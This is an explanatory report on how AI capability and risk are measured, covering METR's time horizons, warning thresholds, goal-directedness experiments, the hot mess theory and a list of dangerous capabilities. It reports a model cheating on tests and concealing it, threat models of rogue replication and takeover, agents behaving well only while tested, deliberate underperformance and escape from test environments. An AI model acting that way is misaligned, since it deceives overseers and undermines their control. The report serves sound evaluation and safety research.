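A 1-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would do well in exams and in most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing patients. A 1-month AGI would be better than experts at founding a start-up or writing an operating system. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always break a longer project into parts.

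He extends the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and he typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The framework therefore allows comparisons between a system and an organisation or a government.

Nobody can run t-AGI as a test, because there is no agreed list of "most cognitive tasks". Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. A reader of Ngo's post compared two tasks that would each take a person about a month, summarising a 10,000-page book and working on the design of a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers). The reader expected language models to manage the summary soon but never the design, because a designer has to build up new concepts that nobody has written about. Ngo replied that a good summary takes more understanding than it seems to, and that he expected AI to master different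 one-month tasks closer together in time than people would think.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's main paper on the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

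METR combined three sets of tasks because no single set was both easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest. One set has 66 small steps from a software developer's work, each taking between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Another, RE-Bench, contains AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, contains other software tasks. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

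Each model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log₂(t ÷ h)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

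Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The two horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them, so b is ln 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.4 logits (a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds). Each doubling of a task's length therefore reduces the odds of success by a third. On the curve, Opus 4.5 has a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task, 71% for a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task, and about 22% for a 40-hour task, which is about three doublings beyond the 50% horizon.

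That last figure is unreliable. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, so there is almost no data to support the curve at 40 hours. The horizon was also very uncertain. *The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published chapter on AI agents, gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the same slope, the chance of completing a 40-hour task would be about 14% at the bottom of that range and 40% at the top.

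The curve may also have the wrong shape. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that Claude models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, but a logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer. If success doesn't fall steadily within the range METR tested, there is little reason to trust the curve outside that range.

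### From half a minute to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for leading models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded figures for most of the older models. METR changed its task suite during this period, so small differences between estimates mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
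| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | From 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four.

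As models improved, METR ran out of tasks that were too hard for them. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its suite and increased the number of tasks to 228. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

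GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem, because METR recorded more cheating by it than by any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. According to The Decoder, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR regarded no value in that range as a reliable measure of what Sol could do. Neither rule is clearly right for judging danger. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but a real attacker is free to cheat, and getting around a barrier that the designers thought secure is itself a dangerous skill.

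On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also calls the capabilities harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These results can be compared only roughly with the older values because the account is second-hand and the suite is new.

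The rise still surprised people who had followed the earlier trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Ngo guessed in 2023 that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. That was close to the rates METR measured, but he expected it to be six or seven years before systems could work coherently over several days. He started from a much lower point because he judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, whereas METR puts GPT-4 at four minutes. His standard, beating most experts at most cognitive tasks, is far stricter than METR's standard of succeeding at half of a set of software tasks.

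### Forty hours as a warning threshold

In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR considered what abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe. One threat model is the automation of AI research, which could lead to Good's intelligence explosion. Another is rogue replication, in which a system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and gets the money or computing power to keep running.

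METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create either danger. A few months later, it applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR called the model a low-risk improvement because it was on trend and nothing critical had changed in its access, design or training. This argument depends on a large gap between today's horizon and the horizon at which danger begins. If the horizon grows at a known rate, evaluators can estimate how long it will take to close that gap.

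Otto's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026) announced a website that tracks benchmarks relevant to an AI takeover and used a task length of eight hours as its reference point. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, commented that METR did not consider eight hours enough autonomy for a takeover and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours. When another reader asked whether this was an official view, Kwa said that "working lower bound" was perhaps too strong. He described 40 hours instead as an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication and for making AI researchers ten times as productive, if METR could measure horizons that long.

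Kwa didn't know exactly how METR arrived at 40 hours, but he said that people can't really start a viable company with plans that take only about a week of work. A system that did something equivalent with a 40-hour horizon, while constantly evading detection, would have to use advantages that people lack and overcome weaknesses that AI systems had in early 2026, such as poor performance against adversaries and alongside other agents. This is a reason to think that systems with horizons well below 40 hours don't pose this particular danger, but it gives much less reason to think that systems above 40 hours are dangerous.

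The distinction matters because Astra may have reached the 40-hour threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was almost four doublings short of it, which would have taken about 16 months to close at four months per doubling, or 27 months at seven. Astra came out about ten months later, so if it did reach the threshold, it did so sooner than either trend implied.

METR has since looked for more direct evidence about AI research. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most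 of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

A doubling of progress is far below the tenfold gain in Kwa's threshold, although they are different quantities. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal votes that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still wait for the same computers to run it.

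Companies also set their own thresholds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is her interpretation of the policy and the report. Earlier, in September, METR used five tasks to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but it stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold (METR, 2026).

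### Tidy tasks and real work

A horizon of 40 hours would be more alarming if it applied to everything a person can do in 40 hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every METR task, none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

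These differences probably matter most for the route to catastrophe that Carlsmith worries about. A system trying to take control would have to deal with people trying to stop it, and one mistake might reveal what it was doing. Other dangerous work, such as writing software exploits, is more like METR's tasks, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software without alerting anyone. The horizon is therefore likely to be a better guide to a system's skill at writing exploits than to its skill at political manipulation.

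METR's update supports this distinction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees found none of the tests useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. We would expect these results if models improve fastest on work that a computer can check.

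Results from inside AI companies are also lower than the chart would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we take the middle of each range and apply the kind of curve METR uses, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with the working week on METR's suite. The March figures imply about 50 minutes, so the horizon at OpenAI would have doubled about every five months. This calculation is very rough because OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success rates also varied widely around the average, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those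 that involved writing code to run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares 80% horizons estimated in the style of METR's chart with those he derives for companies' internal work. The METR-style estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that the chart badly misleads people about what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. His criticism seems right for anyone who reads the chart as a forecast of when AI will do a researcher's job. It is less reassuring about danger, since success on real research tasks at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months.

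*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI. Six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

METR also measures this limit in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, to make training 1% faster. Six models could spend up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above a model's horizon, a person was the cheaper choice. The six didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the figures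 may already be too low.

### How reliable an attacker has to be

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR couldn't confirm this with its present tasks, because a few faulty ones that no model can pass would keep every model below 99%.

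A 50% success rate is poor for an employer, but whether it is good enough for an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour attack, and nobody notices when it fails. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. But if the operation consists of ten such stages, and the attacker gets only one chance at each, the whole plan has about a one in four million chance of succeeding. A criminal group that tries many banks is close to the first case, while a secret plan to seize control of a country is closer to the second.

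The attempts may not be independent, though. METR's percentage is an average over tasks, so a model that scores 50% could succeed every time on half of them and never on the rest, in which case repeated attempts would not help. To learn what a persistent attacker could do, an evaluator should look at the results for each task, which the horizon combines into one number.

### Long work and long plans

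A time horizon measures the hours of work in a task, not how far ahead someone must plan to do it. Someone who buys a field because a railway may reach it in ten years, then waits and sells it, has carried out a ten-year plan with perhaps 40 hours of work. Checking a large company's accounts could also take 40 hours, but may not require planning beyond the next afternoon. A system could therefore be bad at planning over years despite a high score on METR's tasks, or good at it despite a modest one.

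In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. "Horizon" here means how far ahead the agent weighs the consequences, not how much work it does. They argue that an agent that maximises its reward over a long period has a reason to stop people from ever withholding the reward, and so to take control from them. If it is capable enough, it may also recognise a safety test and behave well until the test is over. They conclude that tests can't establish that such agents are safe, and propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

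If they are right, a time horizon can understate risk, because an agent that plans far ahead could fail long tasks on purpose. But their definition may not cover the models METR tests. Developers mostly reward these models for finishing tasks that last minutes or hours, which gives them no obvious reason to care about the distant future. Carlsmith's planning condition is broader and would include an agent that only wants to finish today's task.

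Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had already disagreed in the comments under Ngo's post about whether training on short tasks can produce long-term planners. Ngo expected that systems would continue to struggle to stay coherent over long periods, partly because training on long tasks takes more computing power and time, so developers collect less data. Kokotajlo expected developers to manage with mostly short tasks and a little extra training on longer ones. He thought that once systems were good at everything that takes a person about half an hour, they would soon generalise to much longer work. The rapid rise in METR's horizon fits Kokotajlo's view better, but METR measures working time on software tasks, so the rise doesn't settle the question for plans that last years.

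Writing a plan is different from carrying it out. Ngo predicted in 2023 that by the end of 2025 AI would write better multi-step plans than any individual person in many fields, but that the best people would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. He added that a written plan is of limited use, because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

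In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a long task when given the plan and all the knowledge it requires. The models only had to perform many simple steps, such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. Models that made almost no mistakes on a single step still went wrong over many steps, though larger models stayed accurate for longer. They also became more likely to make a mistake when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering avoided much of this effect.

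These results suggest that part of the rise in METR's chart, from minutes to a working week, may have come from models making fewer slips and recovering from them better. By LeCun's formula for how errors build up, a model with an error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to about 690, so the model's horizon would be ten times as long even if it were no better at choosing a plan.

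The ability to complete long tasks would still make a system more dangerous in the hands of people who supply the plan. To find out whether the system could supply one itself, evaluators would need tasks whose main difficulty is deciding what to do months ahead. They could simulate a company over several years, include decisions that look bad at first but turn out well much later, and compare the system's choices with those of experienced managers. Such a test might involve few hours of work, so the result wouldn't fit on METR's scale.

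## Experiments on goal-directed behaviour

Suppose someone asks an AI system to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and it books one at twice the lowest fare. It may be unable to compare fares properly, or it may have stopped after checking three airlines. A test that records only the price can't show which. METR's time horizon has the same problem, since a model can fail a long task because it lacks a skill or because it stops too early. The difference matters for judging danger because a system that has a skill but doesn't use it might start using it after a change of instructions or a little more training.

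Researchers who want to measure agency separately from ability usually study goal-directedness, which is how far the pursuit of a particular goal explains a system's behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying something has goals when that assumption helps us predict what it does. Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps us predict its next move, but assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

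In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees where the cheese is and goes one way. An observer who assumes nothing about its goals would give each direction a probability of 50%. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, would give the cheese side a higher probability. The measure is how much better the goal-based forecast does:

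goal-directedness = average of [ ln m(a) − ln(1/n) ]

Here a is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and m(a) is the probability the goal-based forecast assigned to that action. The forecast has one adjustable number for how reliably the system picks the better action, and MacDermott and colleagues use whichever value fits best. An unreliable agent can therefore still count as somewhat goal-directed.

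If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based forecast gives that direction a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The random forecast gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that picks a direction at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The scores add up over decisions, so ten perfect choices between two options give 6.9. This means scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

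MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The score fell as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even for an agent that played perfectly, because more ways of behaving then led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target.

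When an agent's goal is unknown, a computer can search many possible goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. But any consistent behaviour fits some goal perfectly, such as the goal of making exactly those moves. To avoid this, an evaluator can consider only goals about outcomes, such as which square the agent reaches, and exclude goals about the agent's own actions. The score then depends on which outcomes the evaluator chooses. If a trading system is trying to influence its supervisor and the evaluator only looks at profits, its score for goal-directedness may be misleadingly low.

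One of their theorems covers cases where a system's choices today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. A system pursuing a goal for next week must then appear at least as directed at tomorrow's state. Evaluators might therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting years, as long as they can describe tomorrow's state fully enough.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It raises a similar objection to looking for goals inside a model, because researchers first have to decide what would count as one. Measurements of goal-directedness do depend on the observer's choices, but that doesn't make them useless. The height of a mountain also depends on where one measures from, and surveyors who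 agree on sea level get the same figure. Evaluators of AI systems have no obvious equivalent of sea level, so they would at least need to publish which outcomes they considered.

The measure also doesn't solve the problem of the flight to Lisbon. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that goes the right way 80% of the time gets the same score as a mouse with an excellent sense of smell that is often distracted.

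### Comparing effort with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this problem by measuring a model's skills first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of skills − random result)

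Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. One model measures blocks well enough to build a 17 cm tower but only reaches 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 75%. Another model measures badly, so full use of its skills would give only 16 cm, which it reaches. It scores 100% although its tower is shorter.

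The four main tasks took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate required several.

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
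| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building a stated arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, the simulation replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To find out what a model would achieve if it fully used a skill, Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on that skill alone. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers shows how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the tower task as it did when estimating a single block.

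The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each task was run 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully.

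Goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built an arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but were no better than the other models at planning and building together, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the same task but scored very highly because they did about as well as their skills allowed.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a further test, a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could either rebuild it or give up. The models that persisted tended to be those with high scores elsewhere, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement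 didn't bring them close to what its skills allowed.

The method assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If a model is careless on those as well, its skills look weaker than they are and its goal-directedness looks higher. A model that deliberately underperformed on every skill test as much as on the full task would seem fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that takes only one measurement may be pursuing brevity and speed quite effectively.

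The results are now old, and they leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the simulation's replies. Everitt and colleagues would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. Until someone runs such tests, a score from stacking blocks is weak evidence of how persistently a model would pursue a goal in a company's computer network.

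A high goal-directedness score also doesn't measure how far a model would go to reach a goal, which matters for judging danger. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for a system to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. But a model scores 100% by using all its skills on the task, and stacking blocks offers little opportunity for misconduct. OpenAI's tests of whether its models overstep an assigned target are closer to measuring excessive goal-directedness.

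### The hot mess theory

In a blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory". He pointed out that the fear of a superintelligence turning the world into paperclip factories assumes it would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are the most intelligent creatures known, and they constantly change their minds and undermine their own plans. If he is right, a higher intelligence score does not imply more goal-directed behaviour, so the two should be measured separately.

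He tested this by surveying 14 volunteers, one of whom had two roles. Four listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well the pursuit of a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

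Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The volunteers all knew him, and all had or were working towards a PhD. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently.

They may also have been judging how easily they could understand each entity. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of a crow's actions. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, develops this objection. A person who sensibly pursues work, family and sleep will look inconsistent to anyone who tries to explain all their actions by a single goal. Having more options also makes more mistakes visible. Someone who leaves a window open while the heating is on seems disorganised, but a thermostat in the same room only seems limited, because it cannot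 close the window.

The result for organisations could come from how the volunteer chose them. Perhaps an organisation becomes well known either because its staff are clever or because it is well run. Organisations with neither quality wouldn't make the list, so the two qualities would appear negatively correlated among those that did, even if they were unrelated in general. The survey is therefore better evidence of how 11 people use the word "coherent" than of how intelligent systems behave.

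### Consistent and random errors

The follow-up measured AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging the attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

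Suppose four automatic tests check a model's attempts to repair a program. A steady model passes the same two tests every time and fails the other two, while an erratic model passes each test in a random half of its attempts. Both pass 50% of the tests on average, but the steady model has an error-incoherence of 0 and the erratic one 0.5. Rerunning may fix the erratic model's mistakes but never the steady model's.

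Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a substantially larger share of their error was still random. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time.

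The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer consistent errors and fewer random ones. On easy questions, random errors fell faster, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistent errors fell faster, so the random share rose slightly, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks got larger, they became better at heading for the right point before they became reliable at reaching it.

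Combining several answers made errors less random. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth and doesn't change the bias. If a model's error consists of 2 units of squared bias and 8 of variance, this reduces the variance's share of the error from 80% to about 29%. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

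Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where developers mistakenly train a model for the wrong goal. A more capable model would then pursue that goal more accurately, and its errors would be mostly consistent.

### What random errors mean for danger

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon after the study, objects that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most experiments. A member of the research team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In a later version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent and that the effect of longer reasoning is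 their most robust finding.

The critique's more basic objection is that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is a poor guide to danger. A model that makes almost no mistakes can have an error-incoherence close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of 0. In the software tests, a model that passes a single test with probability p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p × (1 − p), so its error-incoherence is exactly p. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time therefore goes from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes it more incoherent by this definition even though it has become more dependable. This also explains how errors can become more random while METR's time horizon keeps rising.

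Consistent errors don't have to come from a wrong goal either. A model that always fails the same test may lack the ability to pass it, a problem the two measures of goal-directedness were meant to address. A model that hides its aims could give the right answer every time during the experiment, so there would be no error to divide.

Variation between runs is also different from variation within a run. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment in half of its runs, working steadily at it for hours each time. Its behaviour would count as highly incoherent across runs, but it would pursue the goal quite consistently within each dangerous run. In reply, the team member distinguishes these two kinds of consistency and says that the study covered only variation between runs.

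Rare random behaviour can become almost certain to occur when a developer runs many copies of a model. If a model does something destructive in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Hägele and colleagues mention an AI coding tool that wiped a company's database. Such accidents can do serious damage, but they are less likely to cause permanent harm than a sustained plan is, because people can usually notice an accident and respond.

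One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post rewrote his argument from the point of view of amoebas. Humans are far less coherent than amoebas, so amoebas should have little to fear from them, but people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. The parody shows that a powerful agent doesn't need to be unusually coherent to harm a weaker one. Humans were coherent enough to take control of gorillas' future.

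Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this reply. He describes an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 40% has an effective capability of 40. Incoherence would make systems safer overall only if it grew quickly enough to offset the growth in capability, and neither the survey nor the experiments show that it does.

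### Autonomy in use

How independently a system acts in practice also depends on its permissions and on how closely people supervise it. OpenAI's agents complete a rising share of the company's own research tasks without help, which is a rough measure of that independence. The share could be rising because the agents are more skilled or more persistent, or because staff step in less often.

To separate these causes, a company could record how long its agents work between instructions, how often people correct or stop them, and how often the agents ask for approval. It could then repeat a sample of the tasks with the same model but different permissions. If the agents achieved much more once they could spend money or install software, their access had been limiting them. If they still stopped halfway through tasks whose parts they could do separately, a lack of goal-directedness would be a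 more likely explanation.

### Two scores or one

Readers of Sohl-Dickstein's post also suggested multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the product "general competence". They argued that developers select for both, because customers want systems that finish their work. General competence is a sensible estimate of what a system will achieve in its current form.

For judging risk, it seems better to report capability and goal-directedness separately than to multiply them. A model with a capability of 90 and a goal-directedness of 50% has the same product as one with a capability of 45 and a goal-directedness of 100%. But the more capable model could become twice as effective if someone found a better harness or trained it to persist, while the other has no unused ability. A person who used the more capable model for an attack could also supply the persistence it lacks.

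Researchers also need to specify the goal when they report a goal-directedness score. A model that works hard at what its user asks and stops when told to would score highly on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which alone is no reason for alarm unless the user wants to do harm. A much lower score for the goal of avoiding shutdown could be more worrying. Behaviour in tests may not reveal such a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong aims may be helpful when helping serves those aims. It therefore studies models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

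Current methods for measuring goal-directed behaviour are most useful when the evaluator assigns the goal and the model pursues it in a small artificial world. A low score on these tests shouldn't offset a high score for a dangerous capability, because someone could still find a way to make the model use that capability.

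## Tests of specific dangerous capabilities, and incidents with real agents

Evaluators can list the capabilities a system would need to cause a particular catastrophe and test for each one, instead of measuring its general intelligence. To test for attacks on company networks, for example, they can build a network and see how far the system gets in attacking it. They learn little about the system's general intelligence, but unlike a mathematics score, the result concerns a particular kind of harm.

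### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up the best-known list of this kind. It has nine capabilities:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection afterwards.
- Deception: telling believable lies and keeping track of what to withhold.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
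- Political strategy: gaining influence among many people and groups with competing interests.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles.
- AI development: building new AI systems or adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is an AI model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use.
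- Self-proliferation: escaping its environment, earning money and running AI systems elsewhere.

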